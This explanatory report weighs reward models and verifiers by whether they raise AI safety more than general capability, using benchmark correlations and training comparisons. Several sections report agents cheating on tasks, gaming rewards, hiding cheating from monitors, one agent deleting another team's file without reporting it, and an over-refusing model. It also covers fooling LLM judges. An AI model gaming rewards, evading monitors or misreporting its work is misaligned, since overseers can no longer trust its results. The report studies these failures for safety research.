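# Which reward model and verifier research favors AI safety over capability

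## What reward models and verifiers do, and why improving them has two effects

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to another model's output. Developers of large language models use these scores in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model generates outputs and is adjusted to make high-scoring ones more likely. Reward models became common because many qualities that people want in a chatbot, such as tact, are easy to recognise but hard to write down as a formula. A verifier is any program or model that checks whether an output meets a stated condition, such as giving the correct final answer or following a rule.

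Much research on these scorers is classed as AI safety, because developers can use a scorer that detects lies or dangerous instructions to train models not to produce them. The same research can also make models more capable in general. Reinforcement learning trains a model to do better on whatever the scorer measures, and a better method of measuring honesty may also be a better method of measuring code quality.

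### The training loop

Researchers call the model being trained the policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on these methods, describes the training loop in detail. The loop begins with a prompt from a dataset, such as a question about the dose of a rare medicine. The policy generates several outputs. One might confidently give an invented dose, and another might read "I don't know the dose." A scorer, here a reward model for honesty, gives each output a number. The training algorithm compares each score with the average and adjusts the policy's parameters to make outputs that scored above average more probable and those that scored below average less probable. The loop repeats with new prompts, often for thousands of batches or more.

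The score is only a stand-in for what the developer wants. If training pushes too hard on it, the result is overoptimization: the score goes on rising while true quality falls. The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, a term that keeps the policy close to a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. The policy π is trained to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right),$$

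where x is the prompt, y the output and r the score. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of the logarithm of how much more probable each output has become than under the reference model. An output that is now ten times as probable contributes ln 10, or about 2.3; with β set to 0.1, that takes 0.23 off its reward. A larger β holds the policy closer to its starting point, and a smaller one leaves more room to chase the score.

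Only the prompts and the scorer tie this loop to honesty. The same algorithm makes a model better at programming if programming tasks replace the medical questions and a scorer for correct code replaces the honesty scorer. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, make a similar point about reinforcement learning from human feedback, the version of the loop where the reward comes from human preferences. They class it as domain adaptation, a way of fitting a base model to a use. They argue that it cannot guarantee safety because the people who give feedback are inconsistent and no set of preferences covers every harmful thing a general model can do.

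### Where the score comes from

The most common kind of reward model learns from comparisons. People, or another AI model, see two outputs for the same prompt and pick the better one. The Bradley-Terry formula turns these choices into scores by assuming that the probability of preferring one output depends only on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\left(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\right),$$

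where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Suppose the reward model gives the admission of ignorance a score of 2.0 and the invented dose 0.5. The gap is 1.5, so the formula predicts that a rater will prefer the admission about 82% of the time. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. If the rater did prefer the admission, this loss is 0.20. If the rater preferred the invented dose, it is 1.70, and the correction to the reward model is correspondingly larger. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give exactly the same prediction, so a single score means little without another to set beside it. The formula is also silent about why the rater chose as they did. A rater who likes confident prose will teach the reward model to like it too.

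A rule-based verifier needs no such training. It extracts the final answer to a mathematics problem and compares it with the known one, or runs a set of tests on a program. The reward is usually 1 or 0. Training with these rewards became prominent with Tülu 3, an openly documented model from late 2024, and then with the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. Such checks exist mostly for mathematics and code, and Lambert reports that the training improves performance where they exist. There is no test suite for whether an answer is honest, which is one reason safety research relies so heavily on learned scorers.

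The remaining option is an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's outputs. Lambert reproduces a well-known judging prompt with instructions to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth, ignore the length and order of the two responses, and finish with a verdict for one side or a tie. Changing what such a judge rewards can be as easy as rewriting a paragraph. Judges can also be easily fooled. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) documents judges, including large models such as GPT-4o, that accept empty symbols or nonsensical text as correct solutions. Additional training on synthetic data created for this purpose reduces the weakness considerably. A policy in training will tend to find such weaknesses, since exploiting them earns as much reward as giving real answers.

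These categories overlap in practice. An LLM judge that checks a stated condition is also a verifier, and people have trained reward models only on pairs of correct and incorrect answers.

### What a project leaves behind

A grant proposal on "reward modeling for honesty" could offer any of four things. The first is a target, which is a decision about what earns reward, such as giving an output credit when it matches what the model itself represents as true. The second is a dataset of labelled examples from which a scorer learns that target. The third is a training recipe, the procedure that turns examples into a scorer. The fourth is a general improvement in scoring accuracy that applies to any subject.

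Targets and datasets tend to have narrow effects because their content is specific. Ten thousand labelled pairs of honest and dishonest answers are of little use for training a model to write better compilers. Some experimental evidence suggests that narrow targets can be improved on their own. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods against ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals). For all ten, the top-ranked method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. A separate check excluded any method that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, school mathematics or instruction-following. It did not exclude methods that made the model more capable,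 so the result shows that safety can improve without a loss of ability, but not how much ability rose as well, if at all.

Targets tend to be narrow, but they can be broad. For example, "Which of these answers is better?" rewards knowledge, reasoning and clear writing as well as good conduct. In the Tülu 3 recipe, a stage of training on about a million preference pairs improved the model's conversation as well as skills such as mathematics and coding.

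Methods transfer more easily, and research on honesty provides an example. Representation engineering is a family of methods for reading concepts such as truthfulness and honesty from a language model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. One such method starts with pairs of true and false statements, such as "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is Marseille." A researcher runs the model on both, records the hidden states at the last token, and subtracts one from the other. Over many pairs, principal component analysis finds the direction along which these differences vary most. The researcher then scores a new statement by how far its hidden state lies along that direction.

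*On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro and Devanbu, 2025) kept this procedure but used pairs of correct and incorrect programs for the same task, and replaced the word "truthfulness" with "correctness" at the scoring stage. In one task, adding up the odd numbers at even positions in a list, the score from the hidden states favoured the correct program. The model, CodeLlama 7B, gave a higher probability to a program that looked at the odd positions, and its stated confidence did not favour the correct program either. Using such scores to choose among a model's attempts, without running any tests, raised the rate of correct solutions by an average of 21.3% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, compared with 17.7% for the best existing method. On the harder BigCodeBench the gain was 51.1%, although picking an attempt at random already gave 32.5%.

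The recipe transferred to code, but imperfectly. The best accuracy in picking the correct program out of four ranged from 41% to 63% across models and benchmarks, compared with 25% by chance. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) tested 576 configurations and found none that was best throughout. The best prompt and the best place to read the hidden state differed between the two benchmarks, so anyone who reuses the recipe has to tune it again. Still, nothing in the procedure is specific to honesty. The original pairs were true and false statements, so the recipe arguably always measured something close to correctness, which may be part of why it suits code.

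Ribeiro and Devanbu used their scores to select outputs and did not train a policy on them. *Features as Rewards* (2026) does train on scores from a similar tool. It uses probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal features, as the reward in reinforcement learning, with the aim of reducing hallucinations (false statements that the model has made up). This target is narrow, and most people would count it as a safety gain. But the paper presents the method as a general way to train models on open-ended tasks where an outside judge would cost too much, a problem that capability developers face as much as safety researchers do.

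A recipe can be tried on any goal, but someone has to test whether it works there, because recipes carry over unevenly. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to train a strong model using only the unreliable labels of a weaker one, a stand-in for humans supervising systems smarter than themselves. They measured the share of the performance gap recovered, where 0 means no improvement on the weak model and 1 means the strong model does as well as if it had trained on correct labels. On judging which of two chat responses people prefer, the best method reached 0.97, against 0.23 for the best of the earlier methods that the researchers tuned by hand. They then applied two methods to checking mathematics and code, changing only the settings. The more effective one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, according to *Automated Alignment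 Researchers*, Anthropic's summary of the same work. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code, because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were poor there. When the team tried one of the leading methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was too small to tell from noise.

General scoring ability needs the least adaptation. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) has a language model rate outputs from 1 to 20 on separate criteria, repeats the ratings, and uses the probabilities of all possible ratings instead of only the most likely one. If the model puts 60% on a rating of 14 and 40% on 18, the score can fall between them, so two outputs that would otherwise tie at 14 can be told apart. A Bradley-Terry comparison then ranks the outputs. People can write criteria for honesty or, if they want a stronger coding agent, for code, and they get more precise scores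 either way.

### Two effects, and how to name them

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, call this side effect a capabilities externality. They imagine a researcher who starts from model A and wants to raise a safety metric. Model B scores higher on that metric but is otherwise no more capable. Model C scores higher on both the metric and general capabilities, such as accuracy on typical tasks and reasoning on typical problems. The externality is model C's extra capability. This report uses the term "capability spillover" for a rise in general capability caused by safety research. They argue that a more capable model avoids more mistakes but can also do more damage, so its net effect on safety is unclear, whereas model B is plainly safer than model A.

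Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that training on user preferences tends to make models smarter, because users prefer smarter models. They also note that truthfulness combines accuracy, calibration (stated confidence that matches how often the model is right) and honesty (saying what the model itself represents as true, whether or not it is right). Accuracy is a general capability by almost any definition, so they advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty.

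A complementary idea is differential safety progress, which *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes as technical improvement that raises safety disproportionately to other attributes. More exactly, it is a gain in safety beyond what the same rise in general capability would bring. In an invented example, every 10 points of general ability come with 4 points on an honesty benchmark across existing models. A new method adds 10 points of honesty and 5 of ability. The added ability alone would have brought 2 points of honesty, so the differential gain is 8. If the method had added only 2 points of honesty, the model would still be more honest, but there would be no differential progress. *Safetywashing* found that scores on many safety benchmarks closely follow general ability, as measured by a rank correlation across models called the capabilities correlation.

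Spillover can happen in two ways, and tests on the trained model detect only the first. The policy may become more capable during training, which a mathematics or coding benchmark will show. Or the policy may not change in capability, but another team may use the same recipe to train a model that programs better. This second kind of spillover happened with the honesty recipe that was later used to rank code, and no benchmark run on the original models would have revealed it. Researchers disagree about how much either kind matters.

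The comparison covers five lines of work:

- Harm rewards raise the score of outputs that refuse dangerous requests or handle them safely.
- Honesty rewards favour outputs that match what the model itself represents as true.
- Deception detectors flag deceptive or manipulative outputs, in some cases with a lie detector that reads the model's internal activations.
- Uncertainty-aware rewards take account of how confident the policy, or the reward model, has reason to be.
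- General helpfulness judges grade the overall quality of an output on almost any task.

How much does each of these raise safety, and how much does it raise general ability, for a given amount of researchers' time, computing power and money?

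## How to measure whether a method favors safety

A funder weighing a proposal for a new reward model can ask whether the safety problem will shrink anyway as models become more capable, and whether the method will itself make models more capable. These questions can have different answers, though people often confuse them. For example, training a model out of 500 common medical misconceptions is unlikely to make it a better programmer, but a larger model might drop most of them without help, in which case the project would have little lasting value. Cheating on programming tasks might persist however capable models become, which would make a project to stop it worth doing. But a model that can no longer cheat has to learn the actual task, and it may become a better programmer as a result.

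Scores from many existing models help answer the question about the problem, but testing whether a method favors safety requires an experiment on the method itself.

### Will the problem shrink anyway?

Ren and colleagues studied how safety scores and general ability vary together across models. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, including MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics). They arranged the scores in a benchmark matrix B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 so that benchmarks with widely spread scores would not dominate the rest.

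Principal component analysis then finds the weighting of the 12 columns along which the models differ most, known as the first principal component, or PC₁. A model's capability score is its row of the matrix multiplied by these weights:

$$\text{capability score}_i = (B \cdot \mathrm{PC}_1)_i$$

This one number captured 70.8% of the variance among the chat models, so a model that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others.

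The next step brings in a safety benchmark, turned so that a higher score always means a safer model. The capabilities correlation is the Spearman correlation, across models, between the safety scores and the capability scores. Spearman's measure uses only the order of the models. With no ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where n is the number of models and dᵢ is the difference between model i's rank on one list and its rank on the other. It runs from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order), and Ren and colleagues give it as a percentage.

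An invented case with five models and two ability benchmarks is small enough to work by hand:

| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Capability score | Truthfulness | Resisting sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | −2.0 | 30 | 80 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 0.0 | 45 | 60 |
| C | 60 | 30 | −0.5 | 35 | 85 |
| D | 70 | 40 | 0.5 | 60 | 65 |
| E | 80 | 60 | 2.0 | 55 | 50 |

With only two positively correlated benchmarks, PC₁ weights them equally, so the capability score is the sum of the two rescaled scores divided by √2. Model B is 0.71 standard deviations below average in knowledge and 0.71 above average in mathematics, so its capability score is 0. From weakest to strongest, the models rank A, C, B, D, E on capability and A, C, B, E, D on truthfulness. Only D and E swap places, so the squared rank differences add up to 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. On resisting sycophancy, the order is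 E, B, D, A, C, so the squared differences add up to 36 and ρ is −0.8. In this invented example, more capable models tend to be more truthful but also more sycophantic.

The correlation ignores the size of the differences, so Ren and colleagues also look at the slope of the line through the points. Here each extra unit of capability comes with about 7.4 more points of truthfulness. If the five truthfulness scores had run from 50.0 to 50.4 in the same order, ρ would still be 0.9, but the slope would be below 0.1 and even a large gain in capability would barely change the score. A problem is likely to shrink by itself only if both the correlation and the slope are high.

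### What the correlations were

The table gives some of the results for chat models. The last column replaces the capability score with an estimate of the computing power used in training. Ren and colleagues had this estimate for 21 of the 26 models.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Capabilities correlation | Compute correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages | 88.8% | 91.6% |
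| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that an LLM judge rates highly | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Withstanding jailbreak prompts that people wrote | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding unethical choices in text adventure games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
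| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

For comparison, the 12 ability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The top five rows therefore correlate with general ability at least as strongly as ability benchmarks usually correlate with each other. The table includes QuALITY and GPQA because researchers use them in experiments on scalable oversight, the supervision of models that outperform their supervisors. Whether that work counts as safety research is disputed. About half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated strongly with capability.

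Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge, such as ETHICS, tend to follow capability, while scores on tests of what a model is inclined to do, such as MACHIAVELLI, may not. They warn against relying on this distinction without measuring, and their results vary even within a single benchmark. Within ETHICS, the capabilities correlation is 75.0% for the questions on utilitarianism but only 38.8% for those on deontology. For TruthfulQA, it is 81.2% in the multiple-choice form but 32.8% when models write their own answers and a judge rates only whether these are true. Calibration also correlates highly with capability on some measures but not on others. A proposal that cites "the capabilities correlation of truthfulness" therefore has to name the test and the scoring rule.

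Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to set aside problems that correlate strongly with general progress and to work on those that will persist or get worse. By that standard, a reward that penalizes sycophancy was a better choice in 2024 than one for high MT-Bench scores. But the correlations describe benchmarks rather than training methods, so a method could still reduce sycophancy and improve programming at the same time, despite sycophancy's correlation of −66.8%.

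### Results on newer models

All 26 models date from 2024 or earlier. They include Llama 2, Falcon and Qwen 1.5, and current models are far more capable. Nobody seems to have rerun the full analysis on models from 2025 or 2026.

The closest substitute comes from *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), which used different safety tests and a simpler capability score, the average of rescaled MMLU and GPQA results. Across about 20 models from 2024 and 2025, capability had a correlation of +0.60 with success at multi-turn retail tasks, +0.08 with resistance to jailbreaks, and −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. On the blackmail and leaks test, Mistral-Large misbehaved in 85% of its decisions and o3-mini in 1%. Adding newer models, for a total of up to 41, moved the correlation to −0.16 for blackmail and leaks and to +0.34 for jailbreaks, but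 the uncertainty was too large to show that either relationship had really changed.

Other recent work also finds that safe behaviour is only loosely related to capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures how inclined models are towards dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity and self-proliferation. It reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and a model's rating on LMArena, a site where users vote between chatbots. Ren and colleagues had treated the same site as an alignment benchmark. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) scored 15 models on scenarios about human rights. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability, but its average score for avoiding harm was 0.09 lower. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than Gemini 3 Flash on both, by 0.61 on capability and 0.11 on harm avoidance.

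By contrast, *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer over many steps, found that models better at following instructions were generally safer, especially proprietary ones. Its safety rate excludes runs in which the agent failed to carry out the task, so incompetence does not count as safety. The paper gives safety tuning as one likely reason for the trend, along with better instruction-following and reasoning, but their effects cannot be separated using its data.

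### Why a correlation can mislead

Any correlation across models reflects what their developers have already done. If the companies with the most capable models also spend the most on safety training, safety will appear to rise with capability even if capability contributes nothing to it.

Training can make a large difference to how capability correlates with safety. Among base models, which have not yet had chat training, the correlation between capability and resistance to human-written jailbreaks was −79.2%, compared with −31.4% among chat models. The developer mattered too. After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found that the developer's identity accounted for about a third of the remaining variation in the blackmail and leaking test, and for more than half of it in jailbreak resistance. These figures are rough because each developer contributed only a few models, but they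 suggest that a problem with a high correlation may shrink only for as long as developers keep working on it.

Correlations can also change as models grow. ANLI's creators chose its language problems because they fooled the best models of the time. Ren and colleagues think ANLI may once have measured something distinct from general ability, but by 2024 its capabilities correlation was 81.5%. They recommend measuring again whenever new training techniques come into use. A funder who relies on the 2024 figure for sycophancy assumes that the trend among those models still holds.

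Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation with capability does not make a benchmark good. Random numbers would also have a correlation near zero. Wang and colleagues document subtler faults. R-Judge asks models to spot unsafe behaviour in records of agents at work. A model that always answers "unsafe" gets a headline score of 0.690. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, although all of them could tell safe from unsafe records to some degree. AgentHarm gives agents harmful tasks and counts a failed attempt as safe. Llama 3.1 8B scored as the safest of 18 models, but it also had one of the lowest scores on GPQA, so some of its apparent safety may be an inability to do the harmful tasks.

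Small samples can also mislead. With seven models, Wang and colleagues saw what looked like a clear trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. A capabilities correlation in a benchmark paper is therefore very weak evidence if it comes from only six or seven models.

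### Does the method raise capability? Before and after

The simplest test of a method is to score the policy on general benchmarks before and after training with the new reward. If safety improves and these scores stay level, the method has made the model safer without making it more capable. If the scores fall, the method has a safety tax, a loss of general performance that may discourage developers from using it.

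If both rise, the differential safety progress can be calculated from the slope in the cross-model data. Suppose a method lifts model C in the invented example from 35 to 47 on truthfulness, and from −0.5 to 0 on the original capability scale. At 7.4 points per unit, the added capability would account for 3.7 of the 12 points, which leaves 8.3 as differential progress. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, reports a gain of this kind. It concludes that fine-tuning for safety reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than general scaling would predict.

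A finding of "no change in capability" is informative only if the benchmarks could have detected a change. In Wang and colleagues' data, the typical standard error was 1.6 percentage points for a model's score on 500 MMLU questions and 3.3 points for its score on the 198 GPQA questions. The standard error of the difference between two independent runs is √2 times as large, so a real gain of 4 points on MMLU or 9 on GPQA could be mistaken for chance. Giving both versions of the model the same questions and comparing their answers item by item reduces this error, as does adding questions. Neither helps if the benchmark doesn't test the capability that changed, and MMLU and GPQA do not cover planning or tool use. A benchmark that the policy had nearly solved before training also has little room to show a gain.

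Cheating can distort the comparison too. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) checked 1,518 runs by 22 models on cybersecurity tasks. With ordinary instructions, the average pass rate was 41.5%, but it fell to 26.1% when passes that involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution, were excluded. A safety method that stopped all the cheating could lower the pass rate by as much as 15 points without changing the models' skill. Someone who looked only at the pass rate would report a heavy safety tax. To avoid this, evaluators have to read the transcripts, and even then they will miss some cases. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that the tool it used to search agents' transcripts for cheating may overlook some of it.

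*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) notes that most evaluations equate safety with refusing harmful questions, although recent work also considers how helpful the safe answer is. Under the older definition, a policy that refuses everything gets a perfect score, and a method that makes a policy slightly more cautious appears to improve safety.

### Comparison with an equal-compute baseline

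Researchers can measure the effect of a new safety reward by training two copies of the same model on the same prompts with the same amount of computing power, one with the new reward and one with the reward the developer would otherwise have used. This is fairer than comparing a model before and after training, because developers seldom choose between the new method and no training at all.

Suppose a policy starts at 60 on general ability and 50 on honesty. Training one copy with the honesty reward raises the scores to 64 and 62, while training another with the ordinary reward raises them to 66 and 53. The honesty method is therefore responsible for 9 of the 12 points gained in honesty, and it produces 2 points less ability than ordinary training. A before-and-after test would miss that difference and count the 4-point gain in ability as spillover from the honesty method. If the honesty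 copy had scored higher than the other copy on both measures, the method would have real spillover, since any developer would want it for the ability alone. If the two copies had matched on honesty, the new reward would have added nothing to honesty beyond the effect of ordinary training.

The choice of baseline can decide the result, because a carelessly tuned baseline makes any new method look good on both safety and capability. The compute budget should also include the scorer, because a large LLM judge that reads every output may use as much compute as the training. A comparison at equal compute can miss one form of spillover. If a safety method gives the same result as ordinary training with half the compute, a developer can use the other half to make the model more capable.

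Whether research on reward hacking, in which a policy cheats to get a high score, appears to improve capability depends on the baseline. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) addresses a known weakness of monitors. If a monitor flags cheating and the developer penalises it, the policy may learn to cheat in ways the monitor cannot detect. The paper's method instead confines what the policy learns from flagged outputs to a separate set of parameters, which the developer deletes after training. In tests on small models with simple monitors, the method prevented cheating, including some that the monitors had missed, and the policy still learned the intended task. A policy trained this way is safer and more capable than one that learned only to cheat, but it might be no more capable than one trained with a verifier that nobody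 could fool. Developers rarely have such a verifier, so the cheating policy is usually the more realistic baseline, and against it much work on preventing reward hacking probably has some capability spillover.

### The same recipe with different labels

Neither of these tests can detect spillover that occurs when someone reuses a safety method to improve capability. To check for it, a project can keep the model, training procedure and number of examples the same, but replace the safety labels with labels for task quality. Ribeiro and Devanbu in effect ran this test when they applied an honesty technique to code.

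The result means little until the project compares it with the best existing method for the same task. On HumanEval, Ribeiro and Devanbu's gain was 3.6 percentage points larger than that of the best existing method. Only that difference is spillover, since programmers could already get the rest from the existing method. A recipe that works on code but does no better than the tools developers already use adds almost nothing to capability, while one that clearly beats them is also capability research, whatever its original purpose.

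A negative result is harder to interpret, because the recipe may be specific to safety or the team may have given up too early on tuning it. Wen and colleagues' methods, for example, might have done better on code if the team had adjusted more than the settings. Researchers who want to call their method safe also have little reason to try hard to make it work on code. A funder could ask a second team to run the test, or offer a reward for the best capability result with the recipe.

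By design, swapping the labels does not measure the value of the original labels or the target. It is therefore a weak check on a project whose main product is a dataset of deceptive answers, and before-and-after scores are a better one. A new training algorithm should be tested both ways.

### Cheating rates across current models

Cheating is a useful case for these measures because developers want to reduce it for both safety and commercial reasons. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests launched by the security company in December 2026, reports how often 20 recent models cheat when working as agents. The rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario, in which an agent told to free up space in a shared build cache deleted a large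 file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The table combines rates from both sources.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
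| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Some of the most capable models are among those that cheat least, and newer models from Anthropic and Google cheat less than older ones, but greater capability may not be the reason. The rates also cluster by developer. According to Faisal, the seven lowest all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models, while Google's Gemini 4 models range from 8.0% to 19.5%. OpenAI and Anthropic may simply have trained harder against cheating. Hu and colleagues observe that reward hacks have become more sophisticated and varied as capabilities have grown, which doesn't fit well with the idea that greater capability alone stops cheating. The smaller differences between models may not mean much either, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

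The ranking also depends on the hazard. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest on another Gray Swan test, which hides malicious instructions in material that the agent reads. If general capability drove both results, the two rankings should look more alike.

More direct evidence comes from experiments that change a model's surroundings but not the model itself. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on six frontier models, with about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% cheated after seeing a cheat marked as accepted. Kouremetis found that stern instructions cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. The models' capabilities stayed the same throughout, so cheating rates can change greatly without any change in capability. These results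 also mean that a low rate on Gray Swan's scenarios may not hold when many agents work together.

The measured rate of cheating could fall even as the danger grows. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to search agents' reasoning and actions for cheating, and treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the institute's warning that more capable models may find ways of cheating that are harder to detect and do more damage. If so, better concealment could explain part of any decline among the strongest models.

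Gray Swan's rates are therefore most useful for choosing between finished models. Those models differ in size, data, training and how their developers scored cheating, so we cannot attribute the fall from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 to any one reward model or verifier. To measure the effect of a particular reward model or verifier, a developer would have to train two copies of one model using equal compute, one with it and one without, and then run both on Gray Swan's scenarios and on tasks that leave no room to cheat.

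## Rewards for refusing harmful requests

A model that refuses every request never gives anyone dangerous instructions, so a reward for harmlessness alone is easy to maximise and produces a useless model. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI training run on human ratings that accidentally had this result. The model scored perfectly on safety but refused every harmless prompt in the test. The ratings contained too few examples of bad refusals for the reward model to learn that a refusal can be wrong.

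Researchers therefore combine a signal for harm with one for helpfulness. Their methods differ in who or what judges harm and how much weight that judgement carries.

### A separate score for harm

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained two scoring models on the same set of answers. Raters marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked pairs of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The researchers used the helpfulness rankings to train an ordinary reward model and the harmlessness rankings to train a cost model, which gives higher scores to more harmful answers. Raters agreed with each other more often when they judged helpfulness (69.0%) and safety (66.5%) separately than when they gave a single overall preference (61.7%).

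A limit on harm needs a meaningful zero, which Bradley-Terry scores lack. Dai and colleagues supply one by adding a term to the cost model's loss. It compares each answer with an imaginary answer that lies exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe and has a cost of 0. Harmful answers should then get positive costs and harmless ones negative costs. The policy's training objective is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[C(x,y)\right] + d \le 0,$$

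where θ stands for the policy's parameters and a larger d makes the limit stricter. To enforce the limit, the training algorithm turns it into a penalty with a weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier. In effect, each output earns R − λC.

Suppose a user asks how to read a partner's private messages. One answer gives instructions and scores 3 for helpfulness and 1 for cost. The other is a refusal that mentions the law and suggests ways to raise the problem with the partner, and it scores 1 for helpfulness and −1 for cost. The reward is helpfulness minus λ times cost. If λ is 0.5, the instructions get 2.5 and the refusal gets 1.5, so training reinforces the instructions. If λ is 2, the instructions get 1 and the refusal gets 3. Both get 2 when λ is 1, so the refusal has the higher reward only when λ is above 1.

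The algorithm adjusts λ during training. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which applies the method to models that also take images, gives the update rule:

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha \, \lambda_k \, J_C,$$

where α is a learning rate and J_C is the average cost plus d. With λ at 1, α at 0.1 and J_C at 0.5, λ rises to about 1.05. It keeps rising while the outputs break the limit and falls once they meet it, which lets helpfulness count for more again. Dai and colleagues compared this with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable one.

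After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also found the model much more helpful. Its Elo rating, a score derived from their pairwise comparisons, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. The same run rewarded helpfulness directly, so the gain in helpfulness isn't evidence that training on the harm score also makes a model more helpful. The gain is also little evidence of general ability, because Dai and colleagues relied on judgements of specific answers instead of standard benchmarks.

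Safe RLHF is now mostly a starting point for other methods. It limits an estimated average cost, so a trained model could still exceed the limit on new prompts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical guarantee. An average can also hide a few very harmful outputs among many mild ones, so a 2026 method called RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes replacing the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) makes the trade-off while the model generates its answer, without changing the model's parameters.

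### Written principles and written rules

Human ratings of harm are expensive, and they become outdated when a company changes its rules. *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced them with a short list of written principles. An AI judge uses the principles to choose the better output in each pair, and its choices become training data for a reward model. The aims included training a model to explain its objections instead of giving evasive answers, and letting developers change the rules without collecting new ratings.

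Mu and colleagues object that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the judge too much discretion. Their rule-based rewards break a safety policy into simple propositions, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's request". An LLM judge estimates the probability φ that each one is true, and the total reward is

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i \, \phi_i.$$

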